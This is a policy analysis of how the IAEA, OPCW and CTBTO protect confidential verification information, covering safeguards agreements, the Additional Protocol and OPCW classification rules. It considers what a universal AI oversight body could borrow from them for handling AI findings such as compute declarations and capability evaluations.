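# How the IAEA, OPCW and CTBTO handle confidential information, and what a universal AI body could take from them

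## The three verification bodies and the AI findings in question

Three international organisations check whether states comply with treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays out of weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that states destroy their chemical weapons and make no new ones, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) watches for nuclear explosions. All three are universal bodies, meaning they are open to all states, and nearly every state takes part in each.

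The IAEA, OPCW and CTBTO depend on information that governments and companies would rather keep to themselves, such as the layout of an enrichment plant or the process behind a chemical product. Each organisation therefore has a confidentiality regime, a set of rules, procedures and sanctions to protect information that its members provide or its inspectors obtain. The three regimes differ considerably in how widely they allow information to be shared. These differences now matter for artificial intelligence because governments are discussing international oversight of AI, and a universal AI body would have rivals among its members from the start.

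### How the three bodies work

*The Role of International Organizations in WMD Compliance and Enforcement* (Findlay 2020) describes one basic model behind all three bodies. States accept obligations in a treaty. A permanent staff of international civil servants, the secretariat, runs the monitoring and analyses the results. Governments then decide, through a governing body, whether a member has broken the rules and what to do about it. Every member has a seat in the general conference, but in practice a smaller executive body carries more political weight. These executive bodies are the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors, the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council, and a 51-member council planned for the CTBTO. This division of labour creates a problem for confidentiality, because governments can act on a finding only if the secretariat shares it, and sharing it gives the information to diplomats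 whose own states have interests in the case.

Most verification begins with a declaration, a report that a state must make about its own materials, facilities or activities. In an inspection, members of the secretariat visit the site and check the declaration by counting items, taking samples or reading instruments. The confidential information they bring back is supposed to circulate on a need-to-know basis, which means that people receive it only if their duties require it, whatever their rank.

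The IAEA, founded in 1957, is the oldest of the three. It has some 180 member states, but the number that have accepted its safeguards is more useful. Safeguards are the reports, measurements and inspections the agency uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 191 states had safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025. These states are not equally open to the agency. Of the 191, 144 also had an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. Thirteen had an old form of agreement for countries with little nuclear material, which suspends their duty to file an initial report on that material and the agency's right to verify it. The IAEA no longer draws any safeguards conclusion about those 13 states.

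States send the IAEA accounts of their nuclear material and design information about their plants, and inspectors add measurements and samples. The secretariat also produces sensitive information. For each state, a team of staff works out the routes by which that state could acquire material for a bomb and estimates how long each would take. The IAEA classes these routes as near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five years) or long term (five years or more), and assigns more frequent and intensive checks to short routes and to those that use more sensitive material. States do not submit these estimates, but few would want a neighbour to read them. An AI body would probably produce similar estimates, for instance of how soon a laboratory could build a system with a given dangerous capability, so confidentiality rules that covered only what members submit would leave a lot of sensitive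 information unprotected.

The OPCW verifies the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. In 2025 it had 193 member states. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had not joined, and Israel had signed the convention but not ratified it. Members declare any chemical weapons, former weapons plants, and civilian factories that make or use certain chemicals above set amounts. Inspectors visit both the weapons sites and the factories, and the organisation investigates allegations of use, as it did in Syria. Since the United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in 2023, routine inspections have focused more on industry. The OPCW therefore has the most experience of the three bodies with private companies' secrets, which makes it the closest match for AI, a technology that companies mostly own.

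The CTBTO is a more awkward case because its treaty is not in force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 takes effect only when all 44 states named in an annex have ratified it. These states took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors in the mid-1990s. By August 2025, 187 states had signed and 178 had ratified, including 35 of the 44, according to the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). Of the other nine, the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed.

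The CTBTO is thus still a Preparatory Commission. The 187 signatories make up its plenary, and a provisional secretariat of 340 people does the daily work, on a budget of about $139 million in 2025. It cannot carry out inspections until the treaty enters into force, so it runs exercises instead. The information it handles comes almost entirely from instruments. Its International Monitoring System (IMS), a worldwide network that uses sensors and samples to detect signs of nuclear explosions, is planned to have 321 stations and 16 laboratories, and engineers had installed 301 of the stations by June 2025. The stations send their readings over a closed network to a data centre in Vienna, which processes them and distributes some 14 terabytes of data and analysis a year. A state can name a National Data Centre to receive this material and analyse it for the government. Much of it is less sensitive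 than a factory's records, since seismologists in other countries can often record a strong tremor too.

### What disclosure of an AI finding could damage

An AI finding is information about an AI system obtained by testing, inspection or incident reporting, such as evidence of a dangerous capability. Disclosing a finding can cause three kinds of harm, which require different protection.

One harm from disclosure is the loss of a firm's trade secrets. A competitor that learns how a company trained a model, or how much it spent, gets for free what the company paid to find out. The loss falls mainly on that company, and a court could at least try to put a price on it. Another is harm to a state's security, as when a foreign military learns where a country's most important computing sites are or how far its government relies on a particular model. In both cases, the harm depends a good deal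 on who receives the information.

The remaining harm is to everyone, when the information itself helps an attacker. A working method for making a model assist with a biological weapon is dangerous in almost anyone's hands, including a member state's weapons programme. This is a particular difficulty for a universal body, because a recipient entitled to a document under the rules may also be the one most able to misuse it.

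AI findings fall into five kinds, which differ in the harm they could cause if leaked. No universal body has yet held such findings, so the ratings below are based on the content of each kind rather than on a record of leaks.

| Kind of AI finding | Firm's trade secrets | State's security | Help to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing-power declarations | High | High | Low |
| Evaluation scores | High before a model's release, low after | Moderate | Low |
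| Details of how a dangerous capability was elicited | Moderate | Moderate | High, and often lasting |
| Security weaknesses | Moderate | High if the state relies on the system | High until someone repairs them |
| Incident reports | Depends on detail | Depends on detail | Depends on detail |

A computing-power declaration would list how many advanced chips an operator has, where they are, and perhaps how much calculation went into training a model. Inspectors could visit and count the chips, much as they can check the accounts of nuclear material that states send to the IAEA. Rivals could infer a company's plans from the declaration, and a hostile government could use it to choose targets.

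An evaluation score is a test result, such as the share of a set of hacking tasks that a model completes. Once a model is on sale, anybody with access can run similar tests, so there is little to gain from keeping its scores secret. If the model is unreleased, competitors and other governments can learn from its score how far ahead the developer is. A score may also help malicious users find the most capable model, though it does not teach them how to use it.

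The account of how testers reached the score raises a different problem from the score itself, even when both appear in the same report. It describes elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do through carefully written prompts, extra training or added software tools. Verification and safety conflict here, because an account precise enough for a second laboratory to confirm the result is also precise enough for a malicious reader to repeat it. If the developer has also published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), nobody can recall the copies, and the method may keep working for years.

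Findings about security weaknesses stay sensitive for less time. The weaknesses may be in the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests, or in the computer systems that protect its weights from theft. A developer who learns of a flaw can often fix it, after which publication does much less damage and may help others avoid the same mistake. Secrecy with an end date therefore suits these findings better than permanent classification. Until the flaw is fixed, however, the danger is considerable, because each additional reader could leak it.

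Incident reports are the hardest to classify. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) refers to a recent attack on the British Department for Work and Pensions, then still under investigation, whose speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. A full technical report on such an attack could reveal weaknesses in a government's defences, embarrass a supplier and describe a technique that works elsewhere. A short notice that the attack had happened would carry little of that risk. Incident reports also lose much of their value if they arrive late, since other possible victims need the warning. A regime that held back every report until its most sensitive paragraph was cleared would defeat the purpose of reporting.

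### The universal AI bodies of late 2026

No universal AI body, existing or emerging, has the job of collecting such findings. The United Nations has two forums, whose terms of reference the General Assembly set in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses existing research, which is mostly public. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026, brings governments together to talk. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, judges that neither can lead to binding regulation. Neither has inspectors, and no state has to submit declarations to either of them. The panel doesn't ordinarily need confidential information, and its task of assessing research gives it little basis for requesting any.

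China's project has gone further as an institution. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). By 9 November it had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, a foreign ministry spokesman said in Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force. Any state can join if WAICO's Council approves. The Council decides policy and works alongside a Secretariat.

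Magliveras lists WAICO's functions as matching supply with demand among members, building up their AI skills, aligning strategies and technical standards, encouraging open-source work and cooperating with other organisations, all in the civilian field. The list does not include inspection or declarations, and Magliveras describes no provision allowing or protecting confidential information. China has also assured prospective members that joining will not place unnecessary constraints on their AI development, according to CCTV News' *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), which makes a verification role seem less likely.

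The Council could still write confidentiality rules later. It needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum and decides by consensus or, if it can't reach one, by two-thirds of those present and voting. If WAICO starts work with only three members, two of them could adopt the first rules for everyone who joins afterwards.

Of the current initiatives, Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact" comes nearest to covering AI findings, but its venue is not universal. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to agree it during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. According to the Prime Minister's Office, two of its four guardrails would have developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and have independent experts check how developers manage those risks. The other two concern human control of AI and its use for good. Governments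 and the public would both learn of the risks, but the announcement named no body to collect the incident reports and included no rules for sharing their confidential details. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

China prefers venues centred on the UN partly because of its stated principle and partly because developing countries form the majority wherever every state has a vote. China (2025) told a UN commission that governing AI is a common task for all the world's countries. President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The preference has limits. WAICO itself is outside the UN system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes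 AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), although its founders promise to support the UN's role.

Some Western governments lean towards smaller groups, though the evidence on their reasons is thinner. Magliveras expects the European Union to stay out of WAICO because it already has binding AI rules of its own. Burnham's plan has elements of both the global and the small-group approach. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Britain had offered itself as an honest broker for a global agreement. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Enikos, 2026), drawing on Politico, described the plan as a "coalition of the willing" that must overcome American reservations. Smaller groups can usually agree faster, and confidentiality is probably a motive too, since a government will show a dangerous finding more readily to five allies than to 190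 states. The G20 offers little advantage in confidentiality because China, Russia and the United States are all members.

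## What the IAEA's legal texts require

Of the three bodies, the IAEA has the oldest confidentiality rules and allows the fewest recipients of confidential information. The Statute, the agency's founding treaty, binds its staff to confidentiality. Each state's safeguards agreement sets out what the agency may do with that state's information. An additional protocol, where a state has one, gives the agency more information and adds protections. Internal rules that the Board of Governors approved in 1997 govern daily handling.

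### The Statute and the safeguards agreement

Under Article VII.F of the Statute, the Director General and staff may not disclose "any industrial secret or other confidential information" that they learn through their official duties. Iran quoted the article in a letter complaining about confidentiality, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). The ban covers people who work for the agency but not the governments on the Board.

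The IAEA receives little confidential information under its Statute alone. The Statute lists strong inspection powers, including a right to examine the design of facilities, but Rockwood (2013), in *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards*, points out that these powers do not apply automatically. A state that joins the agency does not have to accept safeguards unless it consents to them, usually by concluding a safeguards agreement. That agreement also contains the confidentiality terms.

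Most safeguards agreements follow a 1972 model for members of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) that have no nuclear weapons. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reproduces the model. Its central confidentiality rule is paragraph 5, which is three sentences long.

Under the first sentence, the agency must take "every precaution" to stop business secrets, and anything else confidential that it learns through the agreement, from getting out. A leak would not necessarily prove a breach, since the agency could take every precaution and still fail to prevent one.

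The text then bars the agency from publishing any information it obtains in connection with the agreement, or passing it to any state, organisation or person. The ban depends on how the agency got the information, so it covers routine facts as well as secrets. The one exception is that specific information about safeguards in the state may go to the Board, and to staff who need it for their official duties, but only to the extent necessary for the agency to fulfil its responsibilities under the agreement. On a close reading, the need-to-know test applies to staff but not to the Board, whose access is limited only by the phrase "to the extent necessary".

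Under the last sentence of paragraph 5, the agency may publish summarised information on nuclear material if the Board so decides and the states directly concerned agree, so each of those states has a veto. These summaries can contain very little detail. The technical arrangements that supplement Iran's agreement, as quoted in Iran's letter, allow the agency to publish a list of facilities holding safeguarded material and the amounts in "effective kilograms", a unit that weights uranium by its enrichment.

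States did not always have this veto. Under the agency's 1960s safeguards system, on which a few agreements are still based, the Board could decide on its own to publish summarised lists of safeguarded items, and needed the states' agreement only to publish anything further. The 1972 model required their agreement for the summaries too. A plausible reason is that the newer agreements cover all of a state's peaceful nuclear material, whereas the older ones often covered particular supplies, so a summary under a newer agreement would reveal more.

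Confidentiality is more limited when a state breaks its agreement. According to Rockwood, the measures available under the Statute then include reporting the matter to all member states, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board can also ask for information to be shared more widely in a particular case. The Director General sent the June 2026 report on Iran, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), to the Board and the Security Council at the same time because the Board had requested this in November 2025.

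Paragraph 8 of the model agreement reduces the amount of information the agency holds. The agency may require only the minimum it needs to carry out its responsibilities. If a state regards some design information as particularly sensitive, it can ask the agency to examine it on the state's own premises. The state then need not send the document anywhere, provided it remains readily available there for further examination. In one respect this is a stronger protection than paragraph 5, because nobody can leak a document from Vienna if it was never sent there, although inspectors will still remember what they have read. The drawback for the agency is that it cannot consult the document at will and depends on the state to produce the same one next time.

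Under paragraph 9, the agency needs the state's consent before it assigns an inspector to the country, and it must propose someone else if the state objects. A state can use this power to keep out a person it suspects of working for a rival. Because a state could also use the power to obstruct inspections, the Director General can refer repeated refusals to the Board.

### The Additional Protocol

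After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991, governments spent several years working out how the IAEA could find activities that a state had not declared. The result was the Model Additional Protocol of May 1997. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including research that involves no nuclear material, the use of each building on a nuclear site, the manufacture of certain equipment and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. Inspectors can also visit more places, often at 24 hours' notice. Three of the protocol's articles deal with the secrets that these declarations and visits expose.

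Article 7 gives a state the right to managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits, such as covered equipment or closed rooms. The state may request it to prevent the spread of information useful for making weapons, to meet safety or physical security requirements, or to protect commercially sensitive information. These limits must not stop the agency from doing what is necessary to give credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

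An AI body would have to settle the same points that negotiators of this wording faced. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) reconstructs the wording's history from the records of Committee 24, where 61 states and two intergovernmental organisations negotiated the protocol. Germany wanted to add classified information to the grounds for managed access. The Netherlands objected that a state could then label whatever it liked as classified, and the committee left the term out. It also dropped a reference to national security interests, which Australia thought open to too many interpretations. Greece asked for the text to say who would judge which inspection activities were necessary. The chairman thought this superfluous because it was generally understood that the agency would judge.

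The state decides whether an item is, say, commercially sensitive, but the agency decides what it must be able to do regardless. Rosenthal and colleagues add that managed access does not reduce what a state must declare about the location. It limits only what inspectors learn there.

Under Article 14, inspectors may communicate freely with headquarters and regional offices, and the agency's cameras and sensors may transmit readings with nobody present. In these communications, the agency must take "due account" of the need to protect commercially sensitive information and design information that the state regards as particularly sensitive. This standard is looser than the "every precaution" required by paragraph 5, but either side can ask for the details of these transmissions to go into a supplementary arrangement.

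Article 15 requires the agency to maintain a "stringent regime" against disclosure. The regime must include general principles and measures for handling confidential information, conditions of staff employment, and procedures for breaches or alleged breaches. The Board must approve the regime and review it periodically. The article covers all confidential information the agency learns, including under older safeguards agreements.

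The secretariat's first two drafts of the protocol had no article on confidentiality. Mexico asked for one in March 1996, and the next draft contained a single sentence. Japan found this inadequate, pointed out that the Chemical Weapons Convention had a whole annex on confidentiality, and asked the secretariat to devise a workable mechanism. Spain wanted the text to set out the agency's responsibility if information leaked, although it acknowledged that there had been no problem so far. The states were therefore preparing for possible leaks, because they were about to hand over far more information.

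Several proposals went further than Article 15 but were not adopted. Germany wanted each member state to treat a breach by an agency employee as a violation of its own secrecy laws. Brazil wanted the agency and the affected state to use all available means against the people responsible. South Korea proposed an independent commission of a small number of states to monitor the rules and check that inspectors followed them. The final text is closest to a Japanese draft, though it requires periodic review instead of the annual reports to the Board that Japan wanted.

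The secretariat mainly argued that practical measures would need constant improvement and that the protocol should not freeze them. Rosenthal and colleagues found that the committee accepted this. The argument is strong because changing a treaty text with more than a hundred separate parties would be very slow, and a 1997 rule on computer security would be useless today. But the flexibility gives states less certainty, because Article 15 entitles them to a regime with specified headings while leaving the secretariat and the Board to decide what happens after a breach and who acts.

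### The regime of 1997

While the committee was still at work, the secretariat filled in those headings with a paper on the protection of safeguards-confidential information, GOV/2897, submitted on 13 February 1997. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997), the Board "generally endorsed" the paper in March but made suggestions, and there was wide support for consulting a group of experts open to all members. On 15 May the Board approved the protocol and asked the Director General to review the confidentiality rules periodically. The experts met on 6 November under an Australian chairman, Steven McIntosh, and the secretariat issued a supplement, GOV/2959, eight days later. The Board then adopted the supplement as well. The two papers still make up the agency's confidentiality regime.

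They start from the premise that spreading knowledge about peaceful nuclear energy is one of the agency's basic activities, but that it has to limit this in the area of safeguards. Iran's letter, which the IAEA circulated at Iran's request, gives the most important rule. A state may ask the agency to classify a particular document as safeguards-confidential, and the agency may never declassify that document without the state's consent. Iran had a grievance and an interest in a strict reading, but the rule is consistent with the veto over publication in paragraph 5.

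A veto without an end date suits information about a nuclear plant's layout, which may stay sensitive for as long as the plant runs. It would be less suitable for information about security weaknesses in AI systems, which becomes less sensitive once the weaknesses are fixed.

Staff still have confidentiality duties after they leave the agency. Under the Staff Regulations, employees may not pass on unpublished information except in the course of their duties or with the Director General's authorisation. They may never use it for private advantage, and they need written approval to publish anything based on it. According to Iran, departing staff must also affirm that they have kept no confidential safeguards documents and promise not to communicate what they know. These duties are difficult to enforce because the agency can dismiss a serving inspector but has much less power over a former one.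 During the 1996 talks, Brazil raised the problem of prosecuting former inspectors and used it to argue for giving the agency less information.

The texts are clearer about the need for a procedure for handling breaches than about what it should contain. The secretariat told Committee 24 that it was considering penalty clauses like those under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It also said that if the agency itself broke an international obligation, the safeguards agreement required the parties to settle the matter under international law. In principle, that gives a state a legal claim, but a company whose designs have leaked is not a party to the agreement and must rely on its government to take up the case.

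The agency forbids people to disclose confidential information, and it also limits what some of them know. When it began routine environmental sampling in the 1990s, wiping surfaces in nuclear plants to look for traces of undeclared work, it adopted guidelines to keep the samples anonymous throughout the analysis. A laboratory worker who does not know where a sample came from has little to disclose. By the end of June 1997 the agency had taken samples at eight enrichment plants in five states and at 39 hot cells (shielded rooms for handling radioactive material) in 26 states.

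The Board has since received several reports on the regime. A list that Rosenthal and colleagues compiled in 2010 includes a paper from November 1998, which contained notices to staff about their obligations, and another from May 1999, and ends with a progress report from February 2002. In September 2024 the IAEA's General Conference urged the Director General to exercise the "highest vigilance" and recalled the Board's request for continued review and periodic reports, so that member states could give their views.

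The IAEA reports publicly on its confidentiality regime in its annual safeguards reports to the General Conference. In 2025 it described the regime's main elements as classification, access on a need-to-know basis and several layers of security controls. It trains staff in security and tests the results. It keeps the more highly classified information on a network with no connection to the internet. The five paragraphs on the regime give no figures for breaches, complaints or disciplinary cases, so outsiders can't tell from them how often the controls fail.

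### The path of a design drawing

Suppose a company planning a uranium enrichment plant has a drawing of the hall that will hold its centrifuges, the machines that enrich the uranium. The IAEA needs design information to plan its inspections, but a competitor or a government that wants nuclear weapons would also like to see the drawing.

A company deals with its own government first. For example, under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule *Communication of information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, a company may ask the commission not to send a particularly sensitive document to the IAEA. The company must identify the document, or the relevant part, and give full reasons. The commission then weighs the company's competitive position against the US undertaking to cooperate with the IAEA. If it grants the request, it chooses a place where the document will remain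 available for examination.

If the drawing stays in the country, an inspector whom the state has accepted reads it there. Any notes the inspector takes back to Vienna become information obtained under the agreement, so paragraph 5 protects them. If the state sends the drawing instead, it can use the State Declarations Portal, a secure website that 127 states had joined by June 2025, and can ask for the drawing to be classified. The drawing then goes into the Department of Safeguards' systems, where staff need authorisation to open it.

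The inspector needs the drawing to check that the company has built what it shows. An analyst may need it too. To estimate how quickly a state could acquire material for a bomb, the agency's evaluation group for that state uses the technical features of an existing plant to judge how long it would take to misuse it. Several levels of senior management and a departmental committee then review the group's plan for inspecting the state before the Deputy Director General approves it. Some of these reviewers may have good reason to ask for the details behind an estimate, while an inspector who works only on other countries would have no such reason. Need-to-know therefore keeps the drawing from most of the agency's staff, but a considerable number may still be able to justify seeing part of it.

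In an ordinary year, the Board would receive no information from the drawing. The annual Safeguards Implementation Report gives the Board the agency's conclusions, the number and type of facilities under safeguards, and the effort and cost of inspections. The public sees a shorter statement, which the Board authorises for release.

Suppose the inspectors find centrifuges where the drawing shows an empty floor. If the question arises under the Additional Protocol, the agency must let the state explain before drawing any conclusion, and must tell the state the result within 30 days of establishing it. If the explanation fails, the Director General may report specific information to the Board. The report would seldom need to include the drawing, since it could just give the number and location of the extra centrifuges. Even that could reveal to diplomats from 35 states something about the plant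 that its owner had kept secret.

The information therefore loses detail at each step as it moves up, from a drawing to an inspector's observation, then to an analyst's estimate and perhaps to a sentence in a report. An AI body could condense an account of how testers elicited a dangerous capability in the same way, so that its governing body received only the conclusion that the capability existed. Governments that doubted the conclusion would then want to see the detail, much as Board members do when a state disputes the agency's findings.

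### What the texts leave open

These texts set out the agency's duties to a state and what the state can complain about, but they cannot show whether staff obey the rules or whether anyone would notice a breach. Rosenthal and colleagues wrote in 2010 that they knew of no violation of paragraph 5, but Iran had already complained of leaked reports.

The number of safeguards agreements is also poor evidence of trust. States without nuclear weapons that join the NPT must accept safeguards whether or not they trust the agency to protect their information. Additional protocols are better evidence because states can choose whether to conclude one. Most states with safeguards agreements have done so, but they may have had other reasons, such as reassuring their neighbours or suppliers.

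Paragraph 5 does not define "to the extent necessary", although the phrase is the only limit on what the secretariat may tell the Board. Iran argues that it rules out detailed information in the Director General's reports. The opposite reading is at least as natural, because the Board has to decide whether a state has complied and can hardly do so on the secretariat's word alone when the state denies the facts. In practice, the Director General decides how much detail a report needs, and a state that disagrees can do little before the report goes out. A clearer rule might list the facts a governing body may receive in a routine year and the further facts it may receive when a question remains unresolved.

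The rules are even less settled once the Board receives a report. The Statute's secrecy duty and the Staff Regulations apply to the agency's employees, while Board members represent governments and report to them. The Statute, the model agreement and the protocol contain no detailed rules on how a delegation must store a report, who in its capital may read it, or what penalty applies if it reaches a newspaper. Iran has objected that the secretariat marks such reports as restricted when it should mark them confidential, and that delegations outside the Board can open them on GovAtom, a website for members. A stricter label would achieve little unless governments also accepted duties for handling the reports that carry it.

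A state that suspects a leak also has no independent body to complain to. Safeguards agreements have general clauses on resolving disputes, but no standing panel investigates breaches of confidentiality. The state must complain to the Director General, whose staff may be responsible, or to the Board, whose members may have leaked the report. South Korea's 1996 proposal would have partly filled this gap. Iran asked for something similar in 2021 and named the OPCW, which has a Confidentiality Commission, as its model.

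## What the Chemical Weapons Convention and OPCW policy require

The OPCW's confidentiality rules, which Iran cited as a model in 2021, are far more detailed than the IAEA's. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* has 23 paragraphs and binds every member. The Policy on Confidentiality (OPCW, 2017), which members first adopted in 1997, sets out the details in more than 60 pages.

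The IAEA and the OPCW differ most in who receives the information. The IAEA keeps a state's declarations inside its secretariat, whereas the OPCW circulates them to all its members, even when that state has classified them. This wide circulation helps explain most of the OPCW's other rules on handling, storage and breaches.

### The Confidentiality Annex

Under the general principles in Part A of the annex, the organisation may require only the minimum information it needs to do its work efficiently and on time. Its agreements must specify as precisely as possible what a state has to show it. These duties cover both civil and military sites.

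Information is confidential if the state that supplied it, and to which it refers, designates it as confidential. The state does not have to show that disclosure would do harm. Information is also confidential if the Director-General judges that unauthorised disclosure could damage the state concerned or the working of the convention. This allows the Director-General to protect material that no state has labelled, such as the secretariat's own inspection plans. In making this judgement, the Director-General must also consider what effective verification requires and the benefits of publishing general information about the convention.

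Part A also requires the secretariat to store information, as far as effective verification allows, in a form that does not directly identify the facility it came from. The OPCW policy implements this with a coding system. Someone who stole a file would see a code instead of the plant's name, although a person who knew the industry might still recognise the plant from the chemicals and quantities. Coding would protect AI developers poorly, because so few companies train the most advanced models that a reader could often guess which company a file described.

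Photographs, plans and other documents that inspectors need only for one facility may be kept there under lock and key instead of going to the secretariat. The IAEA's model agreement allows something similar for sensitive design information, but the OPCW's rule covers more kinds of document.

Part B deals with staff. Each post's written description specifies how much confidential information its holder may see. The secretariat must notify a state at least 30 days before it clears an employee to see confidential information about activities in that state. For inspectors, who visit many countries, notice of their proposed appointment is enough. The annex gives the state no explicit veto over a clearance, but 30 days is long enough to raise an objection. An AI body would need a faster procedure for bringing in specialists in an emergency, such as when attackers are already using a security flaw.

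Employees sign individual secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. The treaty's annex also forbids them to disclose confidential information to unauthorised people, with no end date, even after they leave. A former inspector who left more than five years ago is therefore still bound by the annex but no longer by the signed agreement, which might help in legal action, according to the policy. The secretariat must also consider how well employees have protected confidential information when it evaluates their performance.

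Part C covers inspections, which governments had tried out at chemical plants before they concluded the treaty. A state may take any measures it thinks necessary to protect confidentiality, provided it still demonstrates that it is complying with the convention. It can point out sensitive equipment, documents or areas that are unrelated to the inspection. Inspectors must consider its proposals for protecting them at any stage of the visit, and their report may contain only facts relevant to compliance. A facility agreement can settle in advance which areas of a particular site inspectors may enter, which records they may read and how they will take samples. Part D sets out what happens after a breach of confidentiality.

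### Three classes and the people who assign them

The annex calls for a classification system, and the policy supplies one with three classes.

| Class | Effect of unauthorised disclosure | Examples from the policy |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | Would be prejudicial to the convention, a state, a company or a person | General reports on verification, routine confidential letters, internal working papers |
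| OPCW Protected | May cause them substantial damage | Unpublished details of production processes, inspection reports, inspection plans, facility agreements |
| OPCW Highly Protected | Would cause them serious damage, for instance to national security or commercial secrecy | Samples and the results of their analysis, process diagrams, site plans, lists of customers and the amounts they bought |

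The table has no row for declarations because the policy gives them as an example of all three classes. The state that submits a declaration decides how sensitive it is, so two governments could mark declarations about similar factories differently. Under the policy, states should follow its criteria, but they keep "primary authority" over the information they provide.

If a state sends unmarked information that looks confidential, the Director-General provisionally classifies it and promptly consults the state. The default is stricter during inspections, when inspectors must treat any sensitive information they see as Highly Protected unless the state specifies otherwise. This is sensible because an inspector on a factory floor can't be expected to know which details a competitor would value.

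Secretariat staff who write a document propose its classification, and the Director-General or a delegate makes the final decision. As a rule, a new document must be classified at least as high as the most sensitive material it draws on. If combining several harmless facts produces something more sensitive than any of them, the classification must be higher. An AI body would often have to raise the classification in this way when it compared computing power across several declarations.

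A state must consent in writing before anyone lowers or removes the classification of information it supplied. The rule also applies when the secretariat includes the information in its own documents. Other members and senior officials may ask for a lower classification if they have a clear operational need, but the state can refuse. Without this protection, the secretariat could later relax the conditions under which a state had handed over a document, perhaps under pressure from other governments, and states would have good reason to send less.

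Under OPCW policy, some information may stay classified long after it has stopped being sensitive, because classification lasts indefinitely unless the state specifies a period. The Director-General can ask states from time to time to declassify old records, but governments have little to gain from reviewing them. For findings about AI security weaknesses, it would be better for classification to expire on a set date unless the state gave a reason to extend it.

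The secretariat protects even unclassified information from public release. According to a supplement to the OPCW's handbook on declarations (OPCW, 2008), the public may see information supplied by a member only if that member consents. In 2024 the secretariat introduced a label, "OPCW Official", for all its unclassified material. Odette Melono, then the OPCW's Deputy Director-General, explained in *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2024) that the label was meant to make the treatment of such material uniform and left the procedures for the three existing classes unchanged.

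### Why all members receive the declarations

Under the OPCW policy, an item's class determines how people must store, copy and send it, and need-to-know determines who gets it. A declaration marked Highly Protected can therefore go to all 193 members, while a Restricted memo about office management may go to none of them. In many government secrecy systems, by contrast, a higher classification means that fewer people are cleared to read a document.

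The secretariat applies need-to-know internally much as the IAEA does, and the Director-General makes the final decision in doubtful cases. The secretariat records each time an employee opens confidential material, and anyone reading a Highly Protected item needs written authorisation for that case. To copy one, an employee normally needs the consent of a more senior colleague, and each copy has a number.

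OPCW policy gives member states an "unconditional need to know" the data that assure them of one another's compliance. Under the convention's confidentiality annex, these data are the initial and annual declarations on chemical weapons, former weapons plants and industry, general reports on the results of verification, and anything else the convention requires the OPCW to supply to all members. The secretariat must provide them routinely, without seeking further approval, and a state cannot prevent this by giving the data a higher confidentiality classification.

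This arrangement lets each government judge the others for itself. A country that suspects its neighbour can compare the neighbour's declaration with its own intelligence and may notice that a factory is missing. The secretariat cannot do this on its own, since it has no spies or satellites. Wide circulation also makes it harder to accuse the secretariat of hiding a declaration from some members for political reasons. Most IAEA members cannot make such comparisons, because they see only the agency's conclusions.

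The drawback is that a declaration is only as secure as the least careful government that receives it, and one of those governments may be running a secret weapons programme. Members can probably accept this risk because a declaration mainly lists where chemicals are and in what amounts, which would not show anyone how to make a weapon. The same would be true of a declaration of computing power, but not of an account of how testers got a model to assist with a biological weapon.

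Because so much information leaves the secretariat, the rules also bind the governments that receive it. A state must protect an OPCW document at least as well as it protects comparable national information, and may use it only in connection with its rights and obligations under the convention. If asked, it must explain how it has handled the document and name the people who received it. The IAEA's legal texts have no comparable rules. However, the OPCW depends on governments to answer honestly because it has no power to inspect their files.

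The unconditional right covers only some of the information the OPCW holds. To obtain more for a particular purpose, such as clearing up a doubt about another member's compliance, a member needs approval from the Director-General or a senior delegate, and the consent of the state concerned. The OPCW can share confidential information outside the organisation, for instance with the UN Security Council, if the state concerned consents or if the Executive Council or the conference of all members decides to do so. The policy also requires the Director-General to obtain the state's written consent, which the state must not withhold to avoid its obligations, but leaves unclear whether the Council could override a refusal.

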